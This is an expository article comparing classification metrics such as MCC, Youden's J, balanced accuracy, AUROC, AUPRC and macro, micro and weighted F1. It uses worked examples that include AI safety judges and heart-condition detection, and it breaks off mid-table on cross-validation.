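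The most common objection is that MCC changes with prevalence. *Asymptotic Properties of Matthews Correlation Coefficient* (2024) calls MCC reliable for imbalanced data but notes that this dependence hinders comparisons across datasets. In an invented example from Guesné and colleagues, a model has a recall of 0.68 and a specificity of 0.85 on 2,000 chemical compounds. Its developers then exclude the 1,000 compounds that are too unlike its training data. Recall rises to 0.71 and specificity to 0.89, but MCC falls from 0.520 to 0.377 because the share of positives has risen from 60% to 90%.

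Guesné and colleagues propose to calculate MCC as if half of the cases were positive:

balanced MCC = J / √(1 − (recall − specificity)²)

In their example, it rises from 0.538 to 0.610. This fixes the comparison, but the result is close to J whenever recall and specificity are similar, and it no longer reflects the precision that users would see.

Chicco and colleagues accept the objection. In one of their examples, a classifier with a recall and specificity of 0.7 has an MCC of 0.4 on a balanced dataset, while a better one, with 0.8 for both, has an MCC of 0.3 on a dataset with 5% positives. They advise against comparing MCC values from different datasets and against using MCC to judge how close a classifier is to guessing. *Never mind the metrics -- what about the uncertainty?* (2022) points out that the same group still recommends MCC as a standard measure for all fields. MCC is often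 described as a balanced measure even for classes of very different sizes, a description that apparently came from Wikipedia editors.

Li objects to the guarantee itself, arguing that a good classifier need not have high values for all four rates, because precision and negative predictive value also depend on the population. The objection is right if the aim is to describe the classifier, but people who act on its alerts care about precision.

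*Analysis and Comparison of Classification Metrics* (2022) identifies a different problem with MCC. Among classifiers with the same balanced accuracy, MCC is higher for ones that flag very few or very many cases. With 500 positives and 500 negatives, a classifier that makes 125 errors of each kind has an MCC of 0.50, while one that misses 250 positives and raises no false alarms has 0.58. Both have a balanced accuracy of 0.75. How often a classifier flags cases is neither good nor bad in itself, so the paper recommends expected cost instead. The same objection applies to F1.

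*A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics* shows that MCC and kappa can rise when a classifier makes more errors. This problem matters less with two classes, where an additional error always lowers both scores if the classifier does better than chance.

All of these scores also assume correct reference labels. Foody (2023) warns in *Challenges in the real world use of classification accuracy metrics* that imperfect labels and changes in prevalence can make the measured values of MCC, J and F1 differ greatly from the true ones.

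MCC is safer than F1 when positives are common or when readers do not know which class the researcher called positive, because swapping the labels does not change it. For rare events, MCC behaves mostly like F1. Both give false alarms an unstated weight, which is the aspect of F1 that MCC's advocates criticise least.

### When balanced accuracy hides false alarms

Balanced accuracy is the accuracy a classifier would have if half the population were positive, so it can look excellent when nearly all alarms are false. Chicco and colleagues imagine a test for a disease that affects 101 of 100,001 people. It finds 100 of the sick and flags 5,000 of the healthy. Recall is 0.99, specificity is 0.95 and balanced accuracy is 0.97, yet only 2% of the people it flags are sick, and the MCC is 0.136.

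The test is useful, since a positive result raises a person's risk from 0.1% to 1.9% and a negative result lowers it to about 0.001%. A doctor could sensibly offer everyone who tests positive a cheap second test, but not surgery. Balanced accuracy is the same whichever follow-up the doctor is considering. Chicco and colleagues call J's high value objectively right here, but "clearly misleading" in their next example, where the negatives are rare. The two cases are nearly the same with the labels swapped, so their verdict seems to depend on which question they ask.

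Smits (2010), in *A note on Youden's J and its cost ratio*, explains that using J assumes a cost ratio between misses and false alarms that depends on prevalence. J adds 1/(number of positives) for each hit and subtracts 1/(number of negatives) for each false alarm, so one hit offsets as many false alarms as there are negatives per positive. At a prevalence of 25%, a miss counts as much as three false alarms, and at 75%, a false alarm counts as much as three misses. A single miss and a single false alarm count equally only when half the cases are positive, although Youden wrote in 1950 that his index treats the two errors as equally undesirable.

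J is net benefit at a threshold equal to the prevalence, divided by the prevalence. Smits doubts that real preferences follow prevalence in this way. An oncologist would hardly consider a missed lung cancer less serious in men than in women just because men have the disease more often. But Smits sees a use for J in screening for rare diseases, where a positive result only sends the person to a doctor.

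Using J would have encouraged Finley to issue many more warnings. Suppose he had issued 1,023 more, catching the 23 tornadoes he missed but adding 1,000 false alarms. His balanced accuracy would have risen from 0.76 to 0.81, while his precision would have fallen from 28% to 4.5%. Residents might accept 43 false alarms for each additional tornado caught if a warning meant only watching the sky, but probably not if it meant closing every school in the district.

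### Choosing an AI judge

The case for balanced accuracy is stronger in tasks where nobody acts on individual alarms. *Balanced Accuracy*, a study published by Meta researchers in December 2025, considers judges whose counts developers use to compare models, for example when deciding which one to release. The researchers call the labelled outputs used to test a judge the "golden set".

Suppose a model truly breaks the rule in a share *x* of its outputs. A judge with recall *R* and false-positive rate *f* catches *Rx* of them and wrongly flags *f*(1 − *x*), so the measured rate *y* is:

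*y* = *Rx* + *f*(1 − *x*) = *f* + (*R* − *f*)*x* = *f* + J*x*

For two models with true rates *x*₁ and *x*₂, the *f* cancels when we subtract one measured rate from the other:

*y*₁ − *y*₂ = J(*x*₁ − *x*₂)

A judge with a J of 0.6 therefore turns a true difference of 5 percentage points into a measured difference of 3 points, on average. If J is zero, the measured difference disappears, and if J is negative, the models appear in the wrong order. The Meta researchers conclude that developers should choose the judge with the highest J. They recommend reporting J as balanced accuracy because a scale from 0 to 1 is more familiar.

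They give an example of two judges from their own safety work, tested on 1,000 outputs, 83 of which were violations. One judge is more sensitive and the other more cautious.

| | Sensitive judge | Cautious judge |
|---|---|---|
| Violations caught | 63 | 47 |
| False alarms | 133 | 69 |
| Recall | 0.76 | 0.57 |
| False-positive rate | 0.145 | 0.075 |
| Precision | 0.32 | 0.41 |
| F1 | 0.45 | 0.47 |
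| Accuracy | 0.85 | 0.90 |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.81 | 0.75 |
| J | 0.61 | 0.49 |

The cautious judge has higher accuracy, F1 and macro-F1 (the average of the F1 scores for the two classes), while the sensitive judge has higher balanced accuracy. If two models broke the rule in 5% and 10% of their outputs, the sensitive judge would on average report rates of 17.6% and 20.6%, and the cautious judge 10.0% and 12.4%. The sensitive judge's rates are further from the truth, but they preserve more of the 5-point difference between the models, 3.1 points instead of 2.5.

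The researchers then simulated 100,000 choices between judges. Each time, they created three judges with random error rates and five models that broke the rule in 1% to 50% of their outputs. They scored each judge on a simulated golden set and chose the judge with the highest score under each measure. Separately, they had each judge rate the five models and counted how many of the ten pairs of models it put in the right order. The main text gives 800 golden-set labels and 200 outputs per model, while the appendix gives 2,000 for both.

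| Measure used to choose the judge | Chose the best judge | Average loss in share of pairs ordered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 75.2% | 0.033 |
| Macro-F1 | 70.7% | 0.049 |
| Accuracy | 67.5% | 0.067 |
| F1 | 61.7% | 0.094 |

Balanced accuracy also had the smallest loss when the researchers varied the size of the golden set and the share of violations in it. Accuracy became the worst of the four measures when violations made up 0.5% to 5% of the golden set. Enlarging the golden set beyond 1,000 to 2,000 labels helped little.

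### How far the judge result carries

The simulation is less informative about real judges than its size suggests. It drew recall and the false-positive rate independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, so half of the judges were worse than chance. Such a judge can still have a higher F1 than one that is better than chance. On a golden set with 50% violations, a judge that flags 90% of the violations and 95% of the harmless outputs has an F1 of 0.63, while one that flags 40% of the violations and 10% of the harmless outputs has an F1 of 0.53. The first judge would rank models in reverse order, but developers would be unlikely to shortlist it. The 13.5-point gap between balanced accuracy and F1 may therefore come partly from judges that nobody would use.

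There is also a gap in the argument for J. It gives the size of the measured difference but leaves out the random noise around it. If each model produces *n* outputs and the judge flags a share *y* of them, the standard error of the measured difference is about √(2*y*(1 − *y*)/*n*). As long as *y* is below one half, a judge that flags more outputs has more noise. For two models with similar true rates near *x*, dividing the expected difference by its standard error and using the formula that links J to MCC gives:

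signal/noise = MCC × (*x*₁ − *x*₂) × √(*n* / (2*x*(1 − *x*)))

The best judge for telling two similar models apart is therefore the one with the highest MCC, calculated at the prevalence of violations in those models' outputs. Detecting a given difference takes 1/MCC² times as many outputs with a judge as with perfect labels.

By this standard, the sensitive and cautious judges are almost tied at a prevalence of 8.3%, with MCCs of 0.427 and 0.423. Using either judge would take about five and a half times as many outputs as using perfect labels. The cautious judge is slightly better at a prevalence of about 1% (0.180 to 0.171), and the sensitive judge is better at 30% (0.599 to 0.541).

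The study's second example goes against its recommendation. On a golden set with 20% positives, the first judge catches 25% of the positives and wrongly flags 2.5% of the negatives, while the second catches 20% and raises no false alarms. The researchers call the first judge better because its balanced accuracy is 0.61 rather than 0.60. But its MCC is lower, at 0.353 compared with 0.408. For models with rates near 20%, the first judge would need about eight times as many outputs as perfect labels would, and the second about six times as many. The study rejects correlation and agreement measures on the grounds that they measure the wrong quantity, and its simulation did not include MCC.

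A high J also doesn't mean that a classifier will measure a rate accurately. Of the three classifiers in the fraud example, C has the highest balanced accuracy, but as a judge it would overstate a true rate of 5% fivefold. Developers can correct a measured rate if they know the judge's error rates.

Both the comparison and the correction require those error rates to be the same for every model, as the Meta researchers acknowledge. Language models sometimes favour their own outputs or those of related models. If the sensitive judge's false-positive rate were three points higher for one model than for another, that alone would produce a measured difference of almost three points, about the same as a true difference of five points would produce.

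The choice changes again if someone, such as a moderator, has to review each flagged output. On the golden set, switching from the cautious judge to the sensitive one catches 16 more violations but adds 64 harmless outputs to review, or four for each additional violation. The sensitive judge is the better choice for a team that would accept more than four. A team that would accept fewer should keep the cautious judge, which also has the higher F1. At this prevalence, J would be higher for the sensitive judge as long as the switch added fewer than 11 false alarms per additional violation. If only 1% of the outputs were violations, the switch would add about 36 false alarms per additional violation, yet balanced accuracy would still be higher for the sensitive judge (0.81 versus 0.75).

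## Curves across all thresholds

Balanced accuracy, the MCC and F1 all measure a classifier's performance at one threshold. When researchers compare models before anyone has chosen a threshold, they often plot the results at every threshold as a curve and report the area under it. Two such curves are common, and researchers disagree about which one suits rare events.

### Two curves from one ranked list

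Suppose a classifier scores 13 cases, 3 of them positive. When the cases are sorted from highest score to lowest, the positives rank 1st, 3rd and 7th. The next table shows what happens as the threshold falls and the classifier flags one more case at a time.

| Cases flagged | Latest case | Recall | False-positive rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | positive | 0.33 | 0.0 | 1.00 |
| 2 | negative | 0.33 | 0.1 | 0.50 |
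| 3 | positive | 0.67 | 0.1 | 0.67 |
| 4 | negative | 0.67 | 0.2 | 0.50 |
| 5 | negative | 0.67 | 0.3 | 0.40 |
| 6 | negative | 0.67 | 0.4 | 0.33 |
| 7 | positive | 1.00 | 0.4 | 0.43 |
| 13 | negative | 1.00 | 1.0 | 0.23 |

The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots recall against the false-positive rate. It moves up by a third at each positive and right by a tenth at each negative. The precision-recall curve uses the same rows to plot precision against recall.

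The area under the ROC curve, or AUROC, is the share of positive-negative pairs in which the positive has the higher score. Here the three positives outscore 10, 9 and 6 of the 10 negatives, so the AUROC is 25/30, or 0.833. Researchers usually calculate the area under the precision-recall curve, or AUPRC, as average precision, which is the mean of the precision values with the threshold set at each positive's score. Here it is (1 + 0.667 + 0.429)/3, or 0.698. If we picked a positive at random and flagged it along with everything that scored higher, 70% of the flagged cases would be positive on average.

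A random ranking has an expected AUROC of 0.5, because either member of a pair is equally likely to score higher. Its AUPRC is close to the prevalence on a large test set, because any group of flagged cases then has about the same share of positives as the whole set. On very short lists, chance raises the average AUPRC above the prevalence. With 3 positives among 13 cases, for example, the prevalence is 0.23 but random rankings have an average AUPRC of 0.37.

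Replacing each negative in the list with ten negatives that have the same score would leave the AUROC at 0.833 but lower average precision to 0.412. In the simulation described earlier, Li found that AUROC changed less with prevalence than any other measure.

AUPRC also depends on the software used to calculate it. Finley's forecasts provide only one point between the ends of each curve. Straight lines through that point give an AUROC of 0.761, the same as his balanced accuracy. Average precision gives an AUPRC of 0.162, but straight lines on the precision-recall plot, starting from a precision of 1, give 0.419. The straight lines overestimate the area. If Finley had named further districts at random, each extra hit would have come with about 117 false alarms, so the first extra hit would have lowered his precision from 28% to 13%.

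Chen, Miao and colleagues (2024) compared ten tools in *Commonly used software tools produce conflicting and overly-optimistic AUPRC values* and found both methods in use. For one classifier of immune cells, the tools gave six different values, from 0.416 to 0.684. In a contest to predict a complication of pregnancy, one team ranked first of 13 with some tools and last with others. Most tools gave matching AUROC values. Chen and colleagues advise researchers to name the tool, its version and its method whenever they report AUPRC.

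### The case for precision-recall curves

Saito and Rehmsmeier made the best-known argument for precision-recall curves in *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot* (2015). They simulated classifiers on 1,000 positives with either 1,000 or 10,000 negatives. At one threshold, a classifier found 500 positives in both datasets, but raised 160 false alarms in the balanced data and 1,600 in the imbalanced data. Its precision fell from about 75% to about 25%, while its point on the ROC curve stayed the same. They concluded that a viewer of the ROC curve could easily mistake a poor result for a good one.

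Saito and Rehmsmeier also simulated two classifiers with the same AUROC of 0.8. One has "good early retrieval", meaning that it ranks many positives at the very top. The other ranks few positives at the very top but also few near the bottom. The values below follow from their score distributions, with 1,000 positives and 10,000 negatives.

| | Good early retrieval | Poor early retrieval |
|---|---|---|
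| AUROC | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| AUPRC | 0.51 | 0.23 |
| False alarms at 20% recall | 16 | 543 |
| False alarms at 50% recall | 625 | 1,591 |
| False alarms at 90% recall | 6,561 | 4,377 |

The classifier with good early retrieval has the higher AUPRC, but it is better only up to a recall of about 72%. Above that, the second classifier produces fewer false alarms. A biologist with money for 200 laboratory tests should choose the first, but a screening service that has to find 90% of cases should choose the second, despite its lower AUPRC.

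The two areas can also rank classifiers differently on real data. Saito and Rehmsmeier tested five programs that search for genes of small regulatory molecules called microRNAs. On a set of 111 positives and 13,444 negatives from a worm's genome, RNAmicro had the highest AUROC, 0.886, but an AUPRC of only 0.054. MiRFinder had the highest AUPRC, 0.106, but an AUROC of 0.772. All five programs had low average precision, which a reader would not guess from RNAmicro's high AUROC.

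This is a good reason to show precision, but it does not prove that AUROC is wrong. Richardson, Trevizani and colleagues (2024), in *The receiver operating characteristic curve accurately assesses imbalanced datasets*, point out that anyone who knows the prevalence can calculate precision from a point on the ROC curve. The two classifiers in the table also have the same AUROC on balanced data. AUROC fails to separate them because their ROC curves cross and a single area cannot show where, not because the data are imbalanced.

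### How each area weighs a false alarm

McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, reject the claim that AUPRC is the better measure whenever positives are rare. Their first theorem writes both areas as averages over the positives. For each positive, set the threshold at its score, and let *f* be the false-positive rate there and *q* the share of all cases flagged. With *p* as the prevalence:

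AUROC = 1 − average of *f*

AUPRC = 1 − (1 − *p*) × average of *f*/*q*

In the list of 13 cases, the false-positive rate *f* is 0, 0.1 and 0.4 at the three positives. The average is 0.167, so the AUROC is 1 − 0.167 = 0.833. AUROC gives all false alarms the same weight, but AUPRC divides each false-positive rate by the share of cases flagged, so a false alarm lowers AUPRC more when the model flags few cases.

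In the list, a negative in 2nd place is just above a positive in 3rd, and a negative in 6th is just above a positive in 7th. Correcting either mistake by swapping the pair raises AUROC by 0.033. Swapping the upper pair raises average precision by 0.111, but swapping the lower pair raises it by only 0.024. Correcting a mistake higher on the list always raises AUPRC more than correcting one lower down, according to McDermott and colleagues' second theorem.

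"Always" is too strong, because a swap also changes *q*, which the proof leaves out. Suppose a model ranks ten negatives first, then ten positives, then one negative and one positive. Swapping the last two cases raises average precision 2.6 times as much as swapping the tenth and eleventh. But this requires a model whose top-scoring cases are mostly negative, so the rule is still a good guide for useful classifiers.

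McDermott and colleagues conclude that the choice between AUPRC and AUROC should depend on how the model will be used, not on imbalance. They recommend AUPRC when false alarms are expensive and only the top of the list matters, as when chemists choose a few molecules for costly trials. They recommend AUROC when misses do serious harm, as in cancer screening, or when nobody knows yet how the model will be used.

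This is mostly right, but imbalance still matters. The share *q* includes the negatives, so AUPRC's weights become more unequal as positives become rarer. In the list of 13 cases, correcting the upper mistake raises AUPRC about 5 times as much as correcting the lower one. With ten times as many negatives, moving a positive past one negative raises AUPRC about 9 times as much at the upper place as at the lower.

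Rarity also limits which thresholds people can use. With 471 negatives per positive, a false-positive rate of 1% means a precision below 18%, even if the classifier finds every positive. Users who need higher precision would never choose the thresholds that cover 99% of the ROC curve's width, so equal weights are not always neutral.

### When groups differ in prevalence

McDermott and colleagues also warn that choosing models by AUPRC can disadvantage groups in which positives are rarer. A well-calibrated model gives members of such groups mostly low scores, so mistakes among the highest-scored cases, which affect AUPRC most, tend to involve groups in which positives are more common.

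One simulation had two groups, in which 5% and 1% of cases were positive, and started from an AUROC of about 0.85. At each of 25 steps, a program made 15 slightly shuffled versions of the ranking and kept the one with the best overall score. Selecting by AUROC improved the ranking in both groups. Selecting by AUPRC improved it in the 5% group but made it worse in the 1% group.

Each group had only 100 cases in this experiment, so the 1% group had about one positive in each of the 20 simulated datasets. A second version used 200 cases per group, and the program corrected one mistake at a time. When it selected by AUPRC, it always corrected the highest-scoring mistake. The 5% group again gained more, but this follows almost directly from that rule.

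McDermott and colleagues trained models on four real datasets to predict high income, reoffending, passing the bar exam and death in hospital, then compared groups by sex and by race. They found no consistent pattern when the two groups had similar prevalences. When the prevalences differed more, a high overall AUPRC was more strongly associated with an advantage for the higher-prevalence group than a high overall AUROC was.

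The largest ratio between two groups' prevalences was 2.8, compared with 5 in the simulation. Positives also made up at least 9% of every group, and about 95% of both sexes in the bar exam data. The danger to low-prevalence groups is plausible, but these datasets provide little evidence of how large it is when events are rare.

### How the claim spread

McDermott and colleagues found 424 publications claiming that AUPRC is better than AUROC under class imbalance. They searched manually and also ran a search of more than 1.5 million papers, partly automated with language models. Of the 424 publications, 167 cited nothing to support the claim, and another 135 cited only papers that do not make it.

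Richardson and colleagues trace the idea to Davis and Goadrich, who wrote that ROC curves can look too optimistic when one class is much larger, because many additional false alarms may change the false-positive rate only slightly. This point concerns how to read a curve and does not show that choosing models by the area under the precision-recall curve gives better ones.

The claim is still common. *VAE-Inf* (2026), which introduces a method for imbalanced classification, cites Saito and Rehmsmeier for the view that AUPRC is more informative. *Evaluating Supervised Machine Learning Models* (2026) repeats the warning that AUROC can mislead because the false-positive rate can be low even when there are many false positives. *An Insight on Evaluation Metrics Under the Imbalanced Case of Anomaly Detection* (2026) is more careful, describing AUROC as favouring neither class but not reflecting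 the absolute number of errors.

### The defence of AUROC

Van Calster and colleagues see "no grounds to call AUROC misleading". In their view, it measures how well a model separates people with and without a disease, and nobody should expect it to account for the consequences of errors. They also object to treating imbalance as evidence of how serious those consequences are. Missing a rare disease can have serious or minor consequences. AUPRC is usually lower than AUROC for rare events because the two measure different things, so the gap doesn't show that AUROC is inflated.

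They criticise AUPRC, like F1, for ignoring true negatives, and say that it has no clear interpretation. That goes too far, because average precision is the expected precision when the threshold is set at the score of a randomly chosen positive, as the list of 13 cases showed. But it is an odd quantity for a hospital to want, since no hospital sets its threshold that way.

Van Calster and colleagues agree that no value of AUROC is high enough to show that a model is useful, whether or not the classes are balanced. They point out that dividing all of ADNEX's probabilities by 100 would change neither AUROC nor AUPRC, because the patients would stay in the same order. But at a threshold of 10%, even women at extremely high risk of cancer would no longer qualify for advanced surgery.

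### A heart condition with 471 negatives per positive

In *Wolff-Parkinson-White Detection at 471:1 Class Imbalance*, Altman (2026) trained models to find signs of an extra electrical pathway in the heart, which can cause dangerous rhythms. The data were 66,951 electrocardiograms from two public collections, and 142 of them showed these signs. Altman set aside 6,713 recordings, 14 of them positive, and tested the final system on them once.

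The AUROC was 0.950, compared with 0.5 for random ranking, and the average precision was 0.595, compared with about 0.002. Both values are uncertain because there were only 14 positives, and the 95% interval for average precision runs from 0.35 to 0.85. At the threshold Altman had fixed in advance, the system found 8 of the 14 positives (57% recall) and raised 3 false alarms, giving a precision of 73% and a false-positive rate of 0.045%.

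A reader could not work out these results from either area. An AUROC of 0.950 means that, on average, 5% of the negatives, or 335 recordings, scored higher than a positive. But no more than 3 negatives outscored any of the 8 positives that the system found, so the 6 it missed must have had about 780 negatives above them on average. The AUROC averages over positives that were easy to find and others that were almost impossible to find.

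Altman also reports results at several thresholds for the recordings used in development, 115 of which were positive. The false-alarm counts and rates below follow from those results. They may be somewhat optimistic, because Altman used the same recordings to choose the features.

| Recall | Precision | Flagged per 1,000 recordings | False alarms | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 43% | 91% | 1.0 | 5 | 0.01% |
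| 70% | 75% | 2.0 | 26 | 0.05% |
| 81% | 30% | 5.8 | 217 | 0.4% |
| 93% | 2% | 99.9 | about 5,240 | 9.8% |

Raising recall from 70% to 81% adds about 15 false alarms for each additional positive found, and raising it from 81% to 93% adds about 360. A clinic could accept 15 if a false alarm only meant that a cardiologist looked at the recording again, but it could hardly accept 360. AUROC and average precision are the same whichever threshold the clinic uses.

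Two systems with nearly the same average precision can also make different errors at their thresholds. Altman's final system combined two detectors. Its average precision on the development recordings was 0.717, compared with 0.718 for the better detector alone. On the held-out test recordings, both found 8 positives, but the combined system raised 3 false alarms and the single detector raised 10.

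Altman used average precision as the main measure, citing Saito and Rehmsmeier, because a screening tool's usefulness depends on the cases it ranks highest. On one validation set with 13 positives, logistic regression had the highest AUROC of three methods, 0.976, but its average precision was 0.164, compared with 0.407 for a method based on decision trees. Logistic regression ranked most of the positives fairly high but rarely at the very top.

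Average precision was less useful for comparing the two collections. When Altman trained the better detector on the German collection and tested it on the Chinese one, AUROC fell slightly, from 0.994 to 0.963, and average precision fell from 0.693 to 0.445. But the pattern was half as common in the Chinese collection, which would lower average precision even if the detector worked equally well.

To correct for this, Altman divided average precision by prevalence, and the result rose from 216 to 278. This does not work either, because the highest possible value also rose, from about 310 to about 630. Richardson and colleagues showed in simulations that neither subtracting the prevalence nor dividing by it makes AUPRC comparable across datasets. Recalculating precision at every threshold for a common prevalence, as in calibrated F1, would avoid the problem.

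### Limiting the false-positive rate

If only low false-positive rates are practical, researchers can report recall at one of them. In Saito and Rehmsmeier's simulation, two classifiers have the same AUROC, but at a false-positive rate of 1%, the one with good early retrieval finds 32% of positives and the other finds 4%. Recall at a fixed false-positive rate does not change with prevalence.

Partial AUROC extends this to a range of false-positive rates by measuring only the area under the ROC curve up to a chosen false-positive rate. Richardson and colleagues used a limit of 10% and rescaled the area so that random ranking still scores 0.5. The classifiers in Saito and Rehmsmeier's simulation score 0.71 and 0.57 by that measure. Partial AUROC can reward early retrieval, as AUPRC does, but it doesn't change with prevalence.

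Van Calster and colleagues object that such limits have no basis in decision theory. The threshold needed to reach at least 90% recall, for example, depends on the model and the population. Only the last of the four thresholds in Altman's table reaches it, and moving there from the third adds about 360 false alarms for each extra positive detected. A limit on the false-positive rate can be just as arbitrary. Richardson and colleagues' 10% limit would allow 670 false alarms on Altman's test recordings, which contain 14 positives.

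The objection is weaker when the limit comes from a real constraint. If positives are rare, almost every case is negative, so a false-positive rate of 0.5% means about 5 false alarms per 1,000 cases. A clinic whose cardiologists can recheck 6 recordings per 1,000 has a reason to want to know recall near that rate, which is 81% in Altman's data. If a researcher chose the rate because others use it, recall at that rate doesn't address any particular clinic's needs.

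*Local data augmentation for imbalanced binary classification* (2026) instead limits the share of flagged cases that are false alarms. Its measure is the highest recall that keeps this share below a chosen level, because even a small false-positive rate can produce many false detections. Like F1, this measure depends on prevalence, so the test set should have the same prevalence as real use.

A limit on the share of false alarms applies to all flagged cases together, but the cases added last as the threshold is lowered may include a much higher share of them. At 81% recall, Altman's system raised 2.3 false alarms per hit overall, but 15 per hit among the cases added since the previous threshold. A clinic that would accept at most 5 false alarms for one more hit should therefore not lower the threshold that far, even though the overall figure is below 5. Net benefit, calculated with one hit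 worth 5 false alarms, would be lower there than at the previous threshold.

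## Averaging F1 over classes and test folds

The F1 scores discussed so far describe one class on one test set. Researchers who have several classes, or who repeat a test on different parts of their data, usually report an average. They can calculate it in several ways, and papers often call the result simply "F1".

### Macro, micro and weighted F1

With several classes, a researcher can calculate F1 for each class by treating it as positive and all the others as negative. Macro F1 is the unweighted mean of these scores. Weighted F1 is their mean weighted by the number of cases in each class. Micro F1 is the F1 formula applied once to the total TP, FP and FN across all classes.

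The next table applies all three to Finley's forecasts and to a forecaster who never warns.

| Score | Finley | Never warning |
|---|---|---|
| F1 for "tornado" | 0.371 | 0 |
| F1 for "no tornado" | 0.983 | 0.991 |
| **Macro F1** | 0.677 | 0.495 |
| **Micro F1** | 0.966 | 0.982 |
| **Weighted F1** | 0.971 | 0.973 |

Finley's F1 could therefore be 0.37, 0.68 or 0.97, depending on the average.

His micro F1 equals his accuracy. Each wrong forecast is a false positive for the class he named and a false negative for the class that occurred, so the FP and FN totals both equal his 95 errors. Micro F1 is therefore 2 × 2,708/(2 × 2,708 + 95 + 95), or 2,708/2,803. Micro F1 equals accuracy whenever each case has one true class and one predicted class and the totals include every class.

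Weighted F1 has nearly the same weakness, because "no tornado" gets 98% of the weight. Both averages rank Finley below the forecaster who never warns, which is the problem F1 was supposed to solve. Weighted F1 is therefore a poor choice for anyone who cares about the rare class, although the tidymodels documentation for yardstick, an R package of performance measures, suggests that a weighted average might make more sense when classes are very unequal. *A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics* finds no clear reason to prefer weighted F1 to accuracy.

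Macro F1 ranks Finley higher, but it makes his forecasts look better than the F1 for tornadoes does. When positives are rare, the F1 of the common class is usually close to 1, so macro F1 is about halfway between the rare class's F1 and 1. With only two classes, the rare class's F1 is more informative than macro F1.

Micro F1 differs from accuracy if researchers leave a class out of the calculation. For example, when they score programs that extract relations between people, companies and places from text, they do not count correct answers of "no relation" as true positives. They still count false positives, and omitting some of them can change the score a lot. *About Evaluation of F1 Score for RECENT Relation Extraction System* (2023) corrected the false positive count for one such program, and the program's F1 fell by about 10 points to 65.2 out of 100.

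When a case can have several labels, micro F1 also differs from accuracy, and a large gap between micro and macro F1 often means that a model does badly on rare labels. In *Discrete Diffusion Language Models Are Training-Free Multi-Label Classifiers* (2026), one method for labelling Reuters news articles kept predicting the common label "earn" and had a micro F1 of 41.6 and a macro F1 of 10.9. A second method, which checked each label separately, raised macro F1 to 38.2 and left micro F1 almost unchanged.

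Some researchers calculate F1 for each document and then average the scores. *LearnActCoder* (2026), which tests AI agents that assign billing codes to hospital notes, reports a mean F1 per note of 46.7 for diagnosis codes on the MIMIC-III dataset. On the same dataset, *Beyond ICD Codes* (2026) reports a micro F1 of 56.6 and a macro F1 of 11.7 for one of its models. These numbers do not show which system is better, and *LearnActCoder* warns against ranking its scores against published micro and macro averages.

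### When a class has only a few cases

Macro F1 gives a class with one test case as much weight as a class with a thousand. Binkhonain and Alfayaz (2025), in *Are Prompts All You Need?*, chose it so that the largest of their very unequal classes would not dominate. One task was to sort software requirements into ten classes. The smallest class had 10 requirements, and a tenth of the data was used for testing, which leaves about one test case in that class. If a model gets that case right and raises no false alarms for the class, its F1 there is 1. If it misses the case, the F1 is 0, and macro F1 falls by 0.1. Among prompts that added examples but no other guidance, the best score was 0.90 and several others scored 0.85, so a single requirement could have changed the ranking.

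Macro F1 also affects how developers set thresholds. Lipton and colleagues show that a classifier with no information about a rare label gets the best micro F1 by never predicting that label, and the best macro F1 by always predicting it.

Macro F1 gives all classes equal weight, but each class's precision still depends on how common the other classes are. Macro recall, the mean of the classes' recalls, does not have this problem. With two classes, it is the same as balanced accuracy.

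### Two formulas called macro F1

Some researchers instead calculate macro F1 by averaging precision and recall separately over the classes, then taking the harmonic mean of the two averages. Opitz and Burst (2019) proved in *Macro F1 and Macro F1* that this formula never gives a lower score than the mean of the class F1 scores, and that the gap can approach 0.5.

One of their examples has 100 cases of class A and 10,100 of class B. The classifier labels all the A cases correctly but also labels 10,000 of the B cases as A.

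| | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Class A** | 0.0099 | 1 | 0.0196 |
| **Class B** | 1 | 0.0099 | 0.0196 |
| **Mean** | 0.505 | 0.505 | 0.0196 |

The classifier is wrong 98% of the time. The mean of its F1 scores is 0.02, but the F1 of its mean precision and mean recall is 0.505. The second score is much higher because it averages A's perfect recall with B's poor recall, and B's perfect precision with A's poor precision, before computing F1.

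For Finley, the two formulas give 0.677 and 0.693, so the choice hardly matters. But a forecaster who tossed a coin on each of Finley's 2,803 occasions would get about 0.35 with the first formula and 0.50 with the second. A forecaster who never warned would get 0.495 with both, beating the coin under the first formula but losing to it under the second. Opitz and Burst recommend the first formula, the mean of the class F1 scores, and ask researchers at least to say which one they used.

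### How papers justify their choice

For *A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics*, Opitz read 42 papers that describe classification contests at SemEval, an annual event in which teams build language-processing systems for the same tasks. Macro F1 was the most common measure. Only 10 of the papers gave a formula for their measure. In 31, the organisers gave no reason for choosing their measure or used a stock phrase such as "as is standard". Another 6 gave a weak reason, such as label imbalance, and 5 gave a sensible one.

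"The labels are imbalanced" is a weak reason for choosing a metric because it leaves unclear what the organisers want to measure. They might want good performance on every class, or scores that stay the same if the mix of classes changes, and these goals need different metrics. Leaving out the formula also causes problems. Without it, one team in a 2023 contest trained and tuned its system for one version of macro F1, then learned that the organisers had used the other.

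Opitz also rescored a 2017 contest in classifying tweets as positive, negative or neutral. Among the eight best systems, two shared first place by macro recall, the official measure. By the mean of the class F1 scores, one of these winners would have tied for first with the system that officially came fifth, and the other would have dropped to fourth. By the F1 of mean precision and mean recall, the first winner would have come first, the other third, and the fifth-place system would have tied for fourth. The top systems were within a few points of each other, so the choice of average can decide a close contest, though the rescoring does not show that the wrong teams won.

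### Three ways to score a cross-validation

Cross-validation lets researchers test on all of a small dataset. They split the data into, say, ten parts called folds, train a classifier on nine, test it on the tenth, and repeat until they have tested on every fold. Averaging accuracy over equal-sized folds gives the same result as counting all the errors together, but this isn't true of F1.

Forman and Scholz, in *Apples-to-Apples in Cross-Validation Studies*, illustrate this with 1,504 news articles, 15 of them positive, in four folds.

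| Fold | Positives | TP | FP | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 4 | 4 | 1 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.89 |
| 3 | 4 | 4 | 13 | 0.24 | 1.00 | 0.38 |
| 4 | 4 | 3 | 5 | 0.38 | 0.75 | 0.50 |

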